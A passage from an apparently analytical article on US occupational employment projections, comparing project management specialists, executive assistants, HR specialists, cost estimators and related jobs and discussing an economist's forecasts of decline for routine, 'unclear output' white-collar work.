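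The bureau's projections for jobs with unclear output show the same split between coordinators and clerical support. WageDex, a website that republishes official figures, lists projected growth of 6% for project management specialists between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3.1% for all occupations, and a 2% decline for executive assistants. Both projected changes are small compared with recent ones. Employment of project management specialists grew more than four times as much in three years as the bureau expects it to grow in ten.

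Levanon expects employment of HR specialists and insurance underwriters, which has stalled, to decline. He thinks employment of claims adjusters, cost estimators, and compensation and benefits specialists will start to fall within two to three years. He chose these three occupations because they follow set procedures and are related to occupations where employment has already stalled or declined.

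Cost estimators are the easiest of these to classify, since a client eventually learns what a building cost. HR specialists are much closer to the jobs with unclear output, because an employer rarely finds out how rejected applicants would have performed. If both occupations decline, unclear output will have protected HR specialists less than the professional pairs suggest. Because the survey pools three years of data, a decline starting now would not show its full size before the 2029 figures.
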